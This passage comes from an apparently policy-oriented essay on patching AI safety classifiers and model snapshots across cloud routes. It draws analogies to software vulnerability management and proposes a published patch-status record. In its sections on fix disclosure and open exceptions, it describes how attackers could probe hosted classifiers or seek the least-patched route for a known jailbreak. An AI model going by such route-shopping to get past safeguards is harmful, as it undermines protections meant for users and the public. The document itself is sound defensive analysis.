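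The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and points out that a three-day limit assumes a patch already exists. For models, a cloud provider's deadline should therefore start when it receives a working classifier. A provider that can't finish testing in time could temporarily block the dangerous kind of request.

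CISA's catalogue identifies flaws by CVE number, which jailbreaks don't usually have. The three-day rule could apply to a flaw in the software that serves Claude to a government agency, but it probably wouldn't apply to a prompt that gets Claude to help with an attack. A similar rule for jailbreaks could set the deadline by severity level. It would also need someone to confirm that attackers were using the technique, which is difficult when the developer can't see requests on every route.

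### Limits on old versions

Attackers keep using old flaws. Two of the six flaws that CISA added to its catalogue on August 26, 2026 dated from 2015, according to Compliance Hub (2026). Software projects try to limit this danger by supporting only recent versions.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, supports its three latest minor releases, each for about a year. Under its version skew policy, the program that manages an individual machine can be up to three minor releases older than the central server, but never newer. Administrators therefore know how long they can postpone an upgrade before they lose support or risk parts of the system no longer working together.

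A developer and a cloud could agree on a similar limit, such as withdrawing a snapshot from every route within 90 days of when the developer retires it from its own service. This limit would shorten all eight of the Bedrock retirement tails that last at least 120 days. But it would also force customers off snapshots that have no serious flaw, including some they have good reasons to pin. A more selective rule would apply only to snapshots with a dangerous flaw that the classifiers can't adequately cover.

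Such a limit is easier to enforce for hosted models than for phones, because a cloud company can stop serving a model. In 2020, more than a billion Android phones were probably no longer getting patches, but they still worked and people kept using them. For downloaded weights, the developer can only announce that support has ended.

### Staged rollout and rollback

A fast update can also spread a mistake quickly. Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict between shortening the time attackers have to exploit a flaw and avoiding updates that break other software. A staged rollout lets a company stop if the first users have trouble.

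Stopping an update can also leave devices unpatched for longer. Google halted its December 2021 update for the Pixel 6 before most owners had received it. Rahman (2022) reported that the January update for these phones was also late, leaving most of them on software two months out of date. Some owners risked losing access to their employers' systems, which might reject phones with an old patch level.

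For a model, the size of a route affects how quickly a staged rollout can reveal a problem. Suppose the current classifier blocks 0.5% of requests and a faulty new one blocks 0.6%. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about this many requests for each classifier:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

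Testing the new classifier takes about 86,000 requests. A route with 10 million requests a day that sends 1% of them to the classifier collects 100,000 in a day. At the same rate, a small region with 50,000 requests a day collects only 500, so the test would take 172 days. The region should rely on the larger route's results and check only that the classifier works with its own chips and software.

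The operator could not learn from ordinary traffic on either route whether the new classifier stops a rare attack, so it has to test that with prepared examples before the rollout begins. Rolling back a safety fix is also riskier than rolling back a new feature, because it brings back the original flaw. If the new classifier blocks too many harmless requests, the operator could restore the old one for verified customers and leave the new one on for everyone else.

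### Advance notice

Google tells phone makers about most flaws at least a month before it publishes a bulletin. In 2025 it extended the notice to as much as three months and let companies release patches before the bulletin if they kept the details secret, according to *Query on CVEs* by GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android. By November 27, 2026, GrapheneOS was offering patches from bulletins dated as late as May 2027, according to Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026), so its users can have a patch more than five months before the matching bulletin comes out.

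Longer notice gives slow companies more time to prepare, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 0.2% chance of leaking a flaw in any month. If 20 companies know about it, the chance of a leak is about 4% over one month and 18% over five. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with other affected companies, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A model developer with only three large clouds to notify would run a much smaller risk, 0.6% over one month on the same assumption.

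Advance notice helps less if everyone must wait for the slowest company. Suppose a new classifier is ready today. The developer's own service, which carries 70% of the traffic, could install it at once, but the clouds that carry the other 30% need 14 days. If each route installs it as soon as possible, the average delay is 0.30 × 14, or 4.2 days. If the companies agree to switch it on together, everyone waits 14 days. Users would be less safe, yet version skew and patch latency would both be zero, because they are measured from when the fix first takes effect on any route. Waiting makes sense only if installing the fix on one route first would help attackers on the others.

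### Does a fix on one route reveal the flaw?

A patch for ordinary software often reveals the flaw it fixes, because attackers study the patch. Project Zero treats a public fix to source code as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if the programmers don't mention security.

Attackers can't inspect a hosted classifier, but they can send it the same prompts every day and notice which ones it starts to block. That might reveal the subject of the fix, such as a certain kind of malware, without revealing a technique they don't already know. An attacker who does know the technique will find that it has stopped working and can try it on another cloud with a single request.

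Some fixes reveal more about the problem they address. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps, so a new warning there could show what problem the company had found. Anyone can compare repaired open weights with the originals, although billions of changed numbers are much harder to interpret than a few lines of code. A detailed announcement can reveal more than a published prompt or a comparison of weights.

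The developer of a hosted classifier should usually switch on the fix at once, as long as the technique stays secret. The case for giving hosts the repaired version before its public release is stronger with open weights.

### Where models differ from phones

Classifiers are easier to patch than phones because customers don't have to install anything. This avoids delays like the 11 days that phone owners added and the 45 days that Windows users took to get halfway through patching.

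Checking that the fix works is harder. A phone either has a patch or doesn't, but a classifier stops only a share of attacks. If it blocks all 300 attacks in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attacks would succeed, but learns little about other kinds of attack. Two routes with the same classifier can also get different results if their operators set different thresholds.

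Software patches can be incomplete too, so the difference between software and AI models is smaller than it looks. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examined flaws that needed several patches because similar mistakes existed elsewhere in the code. Two tools designed to find such mistakes performed poorly, even with the first patch as an example. Google reported that half of the previously unknown flaws it saw attackers using in 2022 were variants of flaws that companies had already patched.

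A model fix can have wider side effects than a small software repair, so customers have more to test. A stricter classifier blocks some harmless requests, and retraining the weights to stop dangerous medical advice might change how the model summarises a contract. Snapshots have dates, but no common numbering system covers a model's classifiers, system prompt and serving software.

Which practices help most depends on the kind of fix. Automatic installation with a short deadline would probably save the most time for a classifier, because the main delay is at the operator. With new weights, customers can add months to the delay, so warning them directly and limiting seriously flawed snapshots would help more.

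### What a published patch status could look like

Customers and regulators can't enforce any of these rules unless they know what each route is running. A cloud could publish a short status record for every model endpoint. The record below is an example with invented values, not an existing standard.

Suppose a developer releases a classifier update on October 1, a repair to its serving software on October 12 and another classifier update on October 15. All three take effect immediately on the developer's own API. A cloud provider installs the classifier updates on October 3 and October 19, but by November 5 it still hasn't installed the repair.

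| Field | Example on November 5 | What a customer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Route, region and operator | Cloud B, Frankfurt, operated by Cloud B | Who has to install a fix |
| Model snapshot | March 10, 2026 | Whether this is the version they tested, and whether a repaired one exists |
| Classifier version | 15, installed October 19 | Whether the developer's own API has a newer one |
| Complete up to | October 1 | The date up to which every fix is installed |
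| Last safety update | October 19 | Whether the operator is still installing fixes |
| Open exceptions | October 12 fix, medium severity, due November 11 | What is missing, how serious it is and when it should arrive |
| Access tier | Standard | Whether a difference in behaviour comes from looser safeguards for approved users |
| Test results | Blocks 297 of 300 attacks and 0.6% of harmless requests | Whether the same classifier performs differently on another route |
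| Supported until | June 30, 2027 | How long they have to move to another snapshot |

The "complete up to" date works like Android's patch level and matters because the date of the last update can be misleading. This cloud installed an update on October 19, so it looks almost current, but it has been missing the October 12 fix for 24 days. From the installation dates, a customer could also calculate a patch latency of 2 days for the first fix and 4 days for the third.

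Parts of this idea already exist. Project Zero's list has columns for the date of a fix and the first protected device, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed publishing how long each model takes to fix. In 2023, OpenAI added a field called system_fingerprint to its API responses. Its value could change when the company changed the configuration behind a model, so customers could see that something had changed but not whether the change concerned safety.

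The list of open exceptions could point attackers to the weakest route, so a cloud could show exceptions only to its customers at first and publish them once every route had the fix, or after 30 days if any route still lacked it. An attacker who already knows a jailbreak can find the weakest route without the list by trying each one, and other attackers would learn little from "medium severity".

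Like a phone's patch level, the record would only be the operator's claim. To make that claim easier to check, the developer could give each classifier version a harmless test phrase that only that version and later ones block. Customers could send the phrase through any route, including a relay, to see whether the new classifier was in use. A dishonest operator could block the phrase without installing the classifier, so auditors would still need to send unpublished test requests occasionally.
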